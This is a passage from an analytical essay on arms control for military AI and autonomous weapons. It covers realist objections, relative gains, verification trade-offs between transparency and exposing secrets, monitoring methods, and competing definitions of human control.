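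Nuclear weapons make the dilemma less severe for the states that have them. James Fearon argues in the same collection that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let an attacker destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that states confident they can retaliate have less reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems. The United States and China can therefore probably survive falling somewhat behind. But that would do little to reassure a government worried about losing a conventional war over Taiwan.

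### Who gains more

An agreement that makes both states safer may still fail if it helps one of them more. Joseph Grieco made this argument against the institutionalists in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). On Grieco's account, a state that would gain a great deal from an agreement may refuse it if its partner would gain more, because the partner could later use the difference against it. Grieco expressed a state's utility *U* as

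*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much it cares about the gap. Between allies *k* is low, and between enemies it is high. Suppose that an agreement would raise state A's payoff from 1 to 3 and state B's from 1 to 7. If *k* is 0, A accepts. If *k* is 0.6, the agreement is worth only 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6 to A, less than the 1 it has already, so A refuses.

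Concern about relative gains can also turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual restraint gives each state 5, while a state that deploys alone gets 3 and leaves its rival with 0. If each state also gives weight *k* to the gap between its payoff and its rival's, deploying alone is worth 3 + 3*k*, which exceeds 5 once *k* is above two-thirds. Two governments that would otherwise have trusted each other to hold back then each prefer to deploy, whether or not the other does.

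Setting rules for uncrewed ships is a coordination game, in which a mismatch hurts both sides equally and neither gains on the other. Such rules should therefore survive even between governments that care a great deal about relative power. Concern about relative power is also a weaker obstacle to cooperation when a state has several rivals, since a deal that helps one rival slightly more than the state itself may still improve the state's position against the others.

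Dodge and Hochberg attribute China's interest in AI regulation to relative gains. They say China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would benefit if everyone slowed down. The leaders' public positions are consistent with this. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Trump wrote before September's summit that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi seemed more open to boundaries. But a Chinese government that sincerely feared losing control of AI would say much the same. China's willingness to limit cheap drones would be a better test, because Chinese manufacturers lead the world market. If relative gains explain China's position, it should be less willing to limit drones than advanced AI.

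### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray concluded in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control has never worked because it never can. Gray's "Arms Control Paradox" is that the more motivated states are to fight each other, the less interested they will be in limiting their weapons. Sibylle Bauer, who thinks arms control is still useful, describes this as the view that it is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". Britain and France could easily agree to limit their drones but have no need to. The United States and China might need such an agreement because they are rivals, but on this view their rivalry also prevents them from reaching one.

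Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, applies this reasoning to a century of American diplomacy and rejects the idea that negotiation itself can improve relations between enemies. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* takes the opposite view, that pursuing restraint can help create or reinforce better relations.

Cold War agreements are hard to reconcile with Gray's paradox. The hotline and the partial test ban both came within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in 1972 Washington and Moscow limited missile defences while still preparing to fight each other. A defender of the paradox can reply that relations had already improved enough by then, but that reply will fit any outcome unless someone can measure hostility without looking at whether an agreement followed. The paradox also leaves out rivals who want an advantage over each other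 but not a war, who have the most reason to negotiate.

Gray's argument is more persuasive about deep cuts in useful weapons than about hotlines. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on communication channels despite their disputes over trade and Taiwan, and neither had to give up any weapons.

### The argument from military value

Sceptics can argue more simply, without assuming hostility, that states give up weapons that matter little and keep those that win wars. Armies lost little by renouncing blinding lasers and exploding bullets. Autonomous weapons might offer much more, because they could react faster, be fielded in larger numbers and keep working when their communications are jammed.

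Speed matters most in defence against missiles. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 24 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 80 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the ship can fire at no more than eight missiles, and a salvo of twenty will overwhelm it. Speed is a stronger objection to a rule that requires a person to approve every shot than to the Red Cross proposal, which would allow ships to defend themselves against missiles without such approval.

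The number of machines an army can use at once depends on how many each person can handle. An army with 500 drone pilots can fly 500 remotely piloted drones at a time. If each pilot could instead supervise 20 autonomous drones, the same people could operate 10,000. A limit on autonomy would therefore most disadvantage a country with plenty of factories and few soldiers.

Jamming breaks the radio link a remote pilot depends on. If two armies each launch 100 drones, and jamming stops 70 of the piloted ones but only 20 of the autonomous ones, the army that keeps its pilots in control gets 30 drones to their targets and its enemy gets 80. These figures are invented, but drone warfare in Ukraine shows why armies worry about jamming. The pressure to give up human control is greatest against an enemy that can jam well, so a rule requiring human approval will be easiest to keep against a weak opponent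 and hardest to keep in a war between major powers.

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with weapons that states have successfully limited and judges the prospects for limiting AI to be worse on most of eight dimensions. This is one author's qualitative assessment, but it agrees with much of the realist case.

The argument that states give up only weapons of little value is circular if the only evidence that a weapon mattered little is that states gave it up. It also leaves out the difference between having a weapon alone and having it when a rival does too. A state may want a weapon badly and still prefer that nobody have it.

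Missile defences, for example, would have given a superpower a great advantage if it alone could protect its cities, because it could have threatened its rival without fearing retaliation. Each therefore had reason to fear the other's defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each side to two defensive sites, later reduced to one, and lasted thirty years despite a Soviet radar that Moscow eventually admitted was a violation. In 1987 the two governments also agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 weapons.

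Dodge objects that the Soviet Union greatly increased its warheads after 1972, and that the United States and Russia agreed to reduce theirs after Washington left the treaty in 2002. This is good evidence against the hope that limiting defences would by itself end the offensive race, but weaker evidence that rivals ignore limits on valuable weapons. The offensive agreement of 1972 capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides could keep competing by adding warheads. The United States had already been the first to deploy missiles whose warheads could strike separate targets. A limit on autonomous drones might likewise lead armies to improve their targeting software while keeping a human nominally in charge.

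*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the value of a weapon to argue for restraint. It considers superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities at almost everything. If superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, rivals would have reason to attack before that state finished building it, and losing control of it would endanger the state as well. The paper concludes that states are effectively in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if it trusts the others to do the same. This reasoning applies much less to a drone that keeps flying when the enemy jams its radio, because such a drone can be valuable without being decisive. The argument that states won't give up valuable weapons is therefore strongest for ordinary battlefield autonomy.

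Self-interest can still limit the uses most likely to go wrong. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely signaled an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. No government wants to start a nuclear war over a faulty sensor, so each has reason to keep a person in Petrov's position. Horowitz cautions, however, that during periods of hype militaries may trust a new system too much and stop looking for its errors. Realists can accept all of this, but they would say that such restraint comes from prudence and would exist without an agreement.

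### Whether machines would spare civilians

One argument that limits would do harm is that autonomy could make attacks more accurate. In a 2018 paper to the CCW expert group, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the United States argued that autonomy could help forces identify targets, notice civilians and predict the effects of a strike, and that weapons could destroy or disable themselves if they missed. Russia argued in a 2019 paper to the group, *Potential Opportunities and Limitations of Military Uses of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that such weapons could reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has similarly argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot.

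If this is right, a ban could cause deaths that better weapons would have prevented. But most of the benefits described in the American paper do not require a machine to choose whom to attack. A treaty could allow software that warns an operator about a school bus, or cancels a strike when a child appears, while a person still selects every target. The argument is much stronger against a ban on all military AI, which few governments propose, than against limits on weapons that choose whom to attack.

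More accurate strikes could also do more harm in total. If autonomy halved the number of civilians killed per strike but led an army to strike three times as often, civilian deaths would rise by half. Testing a weapon can't show whether this would happen, because the number of strikes depends on what commanders do once strikes are cheap and safe for their own troops.

### Who answers for a machine's choice

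The United States and Russia have also argued in Geneva that existing humanitarian law is enough because it applies to all weapons. In the American view, the law places duties on people and does not require weapons to make legal judgements. US policy does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires commanders and operators to use them with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, as Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

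In 2026 the Pentagon applied this position to companies, requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In February and March the department took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In June Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says the order set a 90-day deadline and required annual reviews after that. If lawfulness is the only limit, much depends on what the law requires of someone who uses a weapon whose choices are hard to predict.

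Suppose a drone passes its legal review and every test, and a commander sends it to destroy tanks in an area with no known civilians. It mistakes a tractor for a tank and kills the farmer. Neither the commander nor the programmer intended to kill a civilian or had any particular reason to expect it. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a court may find that nobody committed one. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it would be unjust to use weapons if nobody could fairly be held responsible for their actions.

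Soldiers also make honest mistakes without committing crimes, and the state remains responsible for what its forces do, as defenders of existing law can point out. But these points do not settle how much care the commander owed. Under operational limits like those the Red Cross proposes, exceeding the permitted time or area would be a breach even if no one could have foreseen the farmer's death. The accountability problem is therefore a reason to make existing duties more specific, but it does not by itself justify a ban.

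### Rules that bind one side

Dodge and Hochberg mainly fear that a treaty would restrain only the states that obey it. They argue that American courts and officials would enforce an AI agreement, while China's Communist Party would ensure that Chinese organisations could ignore it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They add that the side that complies learns less about the forbidden weapons than the side that cheats. The strongest precedent is biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned them, then secretly ran a huge programme.

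Past Soviet and German cheating cannot establish Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China "intends to cheat" on AI, and not every breach gives the cheat a decisive advantage. States can protect themselves by allowing research on defences, keeping the right to withdraw, and restraining themselves only as long as rivals do. These protections work only if states detect cheating in time, which is much harder with software than with missile silos.

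American compliance is also less automatic than critics assume. The January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that, according to GovCIO Media, can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. The board might be able to waive an internal rule adopted to honour a political commitment. A treaty would be harder to set aside, so the danger of one-sided compliance is greater for binding law than for the political commitments that critics regard as worthless.

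Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China advanced chips and manufacturing equipment while the United States moves as fast as possible. But export controls also need the cooperation of allied governments, whose companies lose sales. Dodge and Hochberg's own article describes restricted chips reaching China through alleged fraud, and Chinese organisations seeking access to them through cloud services.

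### What realism predicts

If realists are right, major powers will accept limits on things they do not want to do anyway, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. They will resist limits on autonomy that would help them against an equal opponent, or agree only to wording that leaves their plans intact. Their positions will follow their relative strength, so a government that takes the lead in a technology should lose interest in restricting it. Any substantial agreement will come after political relations improve.

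If one side could gain by crossing a clear limit, most realists would expect it to do so. Schelling would expect the limit to hold if both sides feared having no limit at all. Stigma should make little difference to a state fighting a weaker enemy, unless that state's allies threaten to withhold something it needs. Realists would find it hardest to explain two hostile powers that each gave up an autonomous weapon useful against the other, and kept to that decision in a crisis when using the weapon would have been to their advantage.

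## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

Governments would worry much less about one-sided restraint if each could see what its rival was doing. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether another state is complying with a limit. It is difficult when a forbidden weapon differs from a permitted one only in its software. Even where inspectors could check compliance, a government may refuse to admit them because they would also see military secrets.

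In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that the access needed to check compliance also reveals a state's weaknesses. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons, for example, also learns how to attack the base. The more common explanation is that states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove that fear by giving its rival enough access to make cheating impossible to hide, and both would then save the cost of an arms race. They argue that states usually don't grant this access because it would expose their weaknesses.

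### How much access a deal needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm secretly, and the other can respond by attacking or by arming too. The first state chooses whether to stay closed, which leaves its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or to open itself to inspection. An agreement then has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** The chance of detection must be high enough to make cheating unprofitable. It has to be higher if the state could arm quickly or would gain a large advantage.
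- **Security.** Access must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement.

If spies and satellites provide enough transparency, the states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise they need a level of access that lets them check compliance without exposing too many secrets, and there may not be one. In the basic model, only one state can arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.

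An illustrative example shows how a deal can become impossible. Let *d* be the probability that monitoring detects a breach. Compared with complying, cheating gains a state 4 if nobody detects it and costs the state 6 if somebody does. Cheating does not pay when

4(1 − *d*) − 6*d* ≤ 0, or *d* ≥ 0.4.

Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to this state, and that the secrets it exposes cost it 5*d*, because the access that makes detection more likely also reveals more. The state will accept monitoring only if

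3 − 5*d* ≥ 0, or *d* ≤ 0.6.

Any detection probability between 0.4 and 0.6 will therefore support a deal. Now suppose that inspectors have to examine a weapon's software, and that this doubles the exposure cost to 10*d*. The state will then accept a *d* of at most 0.3, while deterring it from cheating still takes 0.4. No deal is possible, although both sides would have liked one. (The example treats exposure as a simple cost to the inspected state. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger is that the inspecting state will use what it learns.)

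Their model also suggests, against the realist argument, that a weapon's military value is less of an obstacle to agreement when inspectors can check for the weapon without learning anything else. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could make a deal however tempting the weapon was, because each would learn of a breach by the other at once and so be no worse off than without an agreement. This assumes that the states can bargain over how to share the savings, which would be harder for governments that care a great deal about relative gains.

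### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this largely to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was supporting his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but an inspector who searched them would also have learned how he guarded himself. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

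The trade-off may not have been decisive in Iraq, since many American officials wanted Saddam gone whatever inspectors found. But the case shows that refusing inspections is weak evidence of cheating. A government that won't let a rival examine its drones' software may only be hiding the software's faults.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report any serious breach in time. Aircraft were harder to limit because factories could switch from civilian to military production, and an air force could turn airliners into bombers. Allied inspectors had managed to monitor such limits in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept inspections at home. It had let its stocks of war material run dangerously low, and this was the secret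 it most wanted to keep, partly because ministers feared that France, if it found out, would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

The superpowers faced the same problem in the Cold War. CIA analysts warned in 1951 that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial methods.

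Negotiators eventually found a narrower arrangement for the 1987 treaty. A sensor at a missile factory could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also decided that inspections would embarrass its military more than endanger it. The sensor is an encouraging precedent for AI because engineers designed it to check one fact and reveal little else. However, a drone's autonomy has no size or shape for a sensor to measure, as a missile does.

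### What kind of technology AI is

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is worse for some technologies than for others, focusing on two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wider use makes an inspector likely to see more unrelated secrets.

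| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to a deal. *Long-range missiles since 1970* | Inspections are risky but often unnecessary. *Warships* |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Inspections are necessary but tolerable. *Nuclear material* | The "dead zone", where inspections are both necessary and dangerous. *Cyber weapons; drones since 2006* |

Nuclear inspections show how a state can tolerate close scrutiny. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried about Soviet industrial espionage, yet they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

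Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. They placed five in the dead zone and found an arms control agreement on only one of them, biological weapons, where verification is notoriously weak. Space technology was also among the five. The United States and the Soviet Union held several rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could expose too much. The talks failed, but both countries stopped testing anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s. Even when a technology's place in the dead zone prevents a treaty on what states own, they can still show restraint in conduct that others can see.

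It is less clear whether governments should improve their sensors or change the technology being monitored. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute this mainly to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that missiles had become easier to distinguish from civilian space rockets, because the Soviet Union had begun to put missiles in underground silos while the rockets grew larger and still used well-known launch sites. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, states might help verification more by making military AI look different from civilian AI than by improving their sensors. Satellites cannot observe algorithms, so this seems the better approach for software anyway.

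Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI belongs in the dead zone, but they did not test this. They left AI out of their data, along with other technologies that only enable or enhance weapons. Their prediction is still plausible for much battlefield AI, because a drone that finds tanks can use the same image-recognition methods as one that counts cattle.

Narrower uses may be easier to check. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would stand out from most civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres, and that it would not yet be part of the economy. A government could limit the secrets that checks reveal by keeping the project's computers apart from those that run military AI. They acknowledge that checking would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or use far less computing power.

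States could count large uncrewed warships by their recognisable hulls, even if they could not tell how autonomous each ship was. Software for nuclear command has few uses and no close civilian equivalent, so it should be safer to inspect on Vaynman and Volpe's criteria. But it runs inside some of a state's most secret facilities, and what inspectors would see on the way to the software can matter more than how widely the state uses it.

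### Methods of checking

Lamberth and Scharre discuss four methods of verifying limits on military AI: inspecting code, limiting physical traits, regulating observable behaviour and controlling computing hardware. States could also log the human decision to use force. The table compares the five methods.

| Method | What it would reveal | What it would miss | How soon software could undo the limit |
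|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting code | What the inspected version contains, including weaknesses | Other versions and hidden weapons | As soon as inspectors leave |
| Limiting physical traits | Size, range and payload | The autonomy of permitted weapons | Never by software alone |
| Regulating behaviour | What a weapon does in view of others | Abilities not yet used, and software in headquarters | Overnight |
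| Logging human decisions | Who approved a strike, and when | How carefully that person decided, and weapons without logs | At once, if software approves strikes automatically |
| Monitoring chips and computing | Large training runs | Small models, and copies of finished ones | At once, if a finished model is available |

Inspecting code gives the most direct evidence but exposes the most secrets. An enemy could use software that recognises tanks to work out how to disguise them. Even with full access, inspectors might struggle to predict how a machine-learning system will behave. Lamberth and Scharre regard updates as the greatest weakness of this approach, since changing software is far easier than building another missile.

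Monitoring devices on each weapon could report any change to its code. But an army that installed a routine improvement just before a war might then appear to be breaking the agreement. Another option is to build the permitted functions into hardware that software cannot alter. That would slow cheating, but an army would also have to replace parts to fix a fault or adapt to new jamming.

A treaty could limit weapons' physical traits, so inspectors would not need to examine software and would learn little about a state's algorithms. Governments that feared swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all small armed drones, including piloted ones. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. But armies would have to give up piloted drones, on which they now rely heavily. Soldiers can also get around such a ban by attaching explosives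 to civilian drones. Interwar governments had a similar fear that airliners would be turned into bombers.

Vaynman and Volpe recommend **regulating behaviour** for technologies in the dead zone. The rules of the road proposed for drone ships are an example. However, a state discovers a violation only after the weapon has acted. This may be acceptable when a ship comes too close, but not when a swarm attacks an airfield. The method also fails for nuclear command, where Lamberth and Scharre expect that a rival won't see what role the software plays.

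**Logging human decisions** addresses human control more directly. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version of this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would record what the operator saw and ordered, and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the record with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the record but would no longer match if anyone altered the record. If another state later questioned a strike, the army could release the record for that strike and keep the others secret.

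Depositing a digital fingerprint of each strike record would expose much less than inspecting code, but the fingerprint proves only that nobody changed the record afterwards. An army could invent the record beforehand. Even an honest record could show an operator approving a target every few seconds, which would satisfy a rule requiring a human decision but give the operator little real control. And a government at war might refuse to release records of the strikes its enemy most wanted to examine.

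**Monitoring chips and computing** works best for the largest AI models, which are trained on thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how mechanisms on the chips could help inspectors check what a data centre had trained. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, although an earlier system that concentrated on facilities declared by states repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker concludes that checks on AI chips could become about as manageable as nuclear inspections only if researchers first develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing data, and governments set up a limited system that they can expand.

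That conclusion applies to industrial-scale training but not to most weapons. A drone can recognise vehicles with a fairly small model, and training for such tasks has needed less and less computing power. Lamberth and Scharre report that the amount required for a given level of performance on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a rate that would cut it to one-sixteenth in three years. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, and models can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. Chip monitoring might therefore help with a general model that plans campaigns or cyberattacks, but it would do little to limit autonomous drones.

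### Separating the answer from the secret

All these methods would be more acceptable if they could reveal only whether a country is complying. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers how this might work in a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress but would not limit what either could build.

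Daley expects AI to improve both monitoring and spying. A series of reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and hiring records, or store them until it had better AI to analyse them. The inspected state would therefore have to guess what a rival might learn with future AI from data that seems harmless today.

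Fear of spying can lead a government to restrict inspectors' access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then demand closer inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help, because it also makes the inspected government more nervous.

Daley draws part of this argument from the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests. A limit on military AI would require a similar judgement about how much doubt to accept, and technical experts could not make it alone.

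Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that inspection systems should separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what they collect, keep and disclose. In the worked example, filtering would have to cut the exposure cost by at least a quarter, from 10*d* to 7.5*d*, before any deal was possible. Daley cites recent work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers such methods unproven for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

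A neutral inspectorate could filter out some of the secrets by reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman see promise in this, but both sides would have to trust the inspectors to report cheating and keep everything else secret. After what happened with the inspections in Iraq, a government might reasonably doubt that the inspectors could keep a major power's spies out.

### Finding out in time

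Verification also has to be quick. Daley notes that detecting a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the finished model provides information but no warning. The repeated game used earlier shows how delay weakens restraint. If a breach stays hidden for *n* rounds, the cheater receives 5 in each of them before the payoff falls to 1. With *w* again as the weight on the next round, restraint is at least as good when

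3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5(1 − *w*ⁿ)/(1 − *w*) + *w*ⁿ/(1 − *w*).

This simplifies to *w*ⁿ ≥ 0.5. If detection takes three rounds instead of one, the minimum weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.79, and for six rounds it is about 0.89. A government with a weight of 0.7 would therefore keep a limit if its rival could check every round, but break it if the rival could check only every third round.

The time available can also shrink while both sides comply. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in frontier AI (the most advanced general models), not a limit on weapons. Two countries stop making their models more capable but keep acquiring chips. The later one of them secretly resumes its research, the faster it advances, because it has more computing power by then.

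In Gan's main scenario, the weaker country is six months behind. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to secretly overtake the stronger country. After a year of full compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from cooperation, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds. If the other country discovers the advance in time, it resumes its own research and the race begins. Let *p* be the chance that it does not discover the advance in time. Cheating does not pay when

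3.2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5, or *p* ≤ 0.68.

Monitoring therefore needs only about a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time to make cheating unprofitable, though a state that cheated anyway would usually succeed. As the available time shrinks, inspectors must work harder to maintain that chance, and with Gan's numbers the cost exceeds the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the countries cannot cooperate at all. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

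Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the danger of exposing secrets. Including that danger in the calculation would make agreement harder. If the harm from exposure were as large for each country as the burden of monitoring, the total burden would double, and on Gan's numbers the pause could not begin.

The relation between response time and monitoring also applies to weapons, though the dates do not, because they depend on the growth of computing power and the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose two states agree to keep pilots in control of their drones, but both continue to build drones that could fly autonomously after an update. If each fleet grows from 1,000 to 50,000, neither state has broken the rule, but a breach would be far more dangerous. A cap on the number of drones would slow this growth, and inspectors can count drones more easily than they can read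 code.

Quick software updates also help the state that responds. If one army can make its drones autonomous in a day, its rival may be able to do the same the next day. Cheating then brings a large advantage only if the first attack does serious damage or the rival has no software ready. A state can protect itself by developing and testing autonomous software without installing it, but its rival must then plan for the whole fleet becoming autonomous overnight.

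## Whether there is a clear limit to agree on

Inspectors can check compliance with a limit only if the parties agree on what it forbids. Governments have not agreed on this for autonomous weapons, partly because the differences between these weapons and others, and among the weapons themselves, are small and gradual.

### Why autonomy has few natural boundaries

According to CSIS, a Ukrainian or Russian attack with a single small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer preparing the explosive and a commander who decides whether to strike. Software can take over these tasks gradually. It might first keep the drone flying when the radio link fails, then pick out vehicles on the screen, then rank them, then follow the chosen one in the final dive. The commander still decides whether to strike after each change, but has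 less to decide each time.

Experts can disagree about how autonomous the same weapon is. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Russia's V2U drone as reportedly able to find, select and attack a target without an operator. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone with complete autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper refers to Russia's "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

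The choice of target is also a matter of degree. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. In an example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. An army could widen the group from these tanks to any tank in the valley, and then to any armoured vehicle, without changing the drones.

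Some weapons can operate with or without human approval of each attack. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. The decision to attack can also be made by software at headquarters, which chooses the coordinates and sends a quite simple drone to them. CSIS would therefore count the targeting software as a weapon, which closes a loophole but makes compliance harder for an opponent to observe.

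### What the official wordings permit

There is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so governments and campaigners have mostly argued about the human's role instead.

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not in control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gave a more exact definition. The system must respond to the moral reasons that people have for and against an action, and its actions must be traceable to someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. This definition does not require a person to approve each attack. Two people who support meaningful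 human control could therefore disagree about whether a particular drone is under such control.

The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The policy dates from 2012, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is its second edition. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon, without controlling what it does afterwards. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt.

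American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the second edition for not clarifying it. But the vagueness may have restrained the Pentagon more than the text required. Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders took the unclear review process for a barrier to autonomous weapons. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 edition, no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the review.

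The 90 days that Trump allowed for rewriting the directive ended in early September 2026, and it is not clear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify more of what that requires. According to Arms Control Today, operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The House version leaves more for the Pentagon to decide.

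The CCW expert group combined the two terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" is as flexible as "appropriate" in the American wording, although the group's December 2025 draft made the phrase somewhat more specific by setting limits on targets, area and time.

China would prohibit only what it calls **"unacceptable" autonomous weapons**. Its 2022 paper to the expert group lists five characteristics:

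- The weapon is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

The paper leaves its list of characteristics open. But if a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, adding an off switch would make it acceptable. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, and few armies would want a weapon they could not stop. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that a definition requiring a weapon to exceed human expectations excludes most systems that armies have or will soon have.

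The table shows how each wording might apply to three cases. The entries are interpretations, because the texts do not settle them.

| Wording | An officer approves targets from a list in a few seconds each | Drones hunt tanks in a valley for an hour, and an officer can recall them | The same drones, but nobody can recall them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Not enough, on Article 36's view | Disputed | Probably forbidden |
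| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Permitted | Permitted after senior review | Possibly permitted after senior review |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Unclear | Permitted within limits on area and time | Permitted if the drones destroy or deactivate themselves, under the December 2025 draft |
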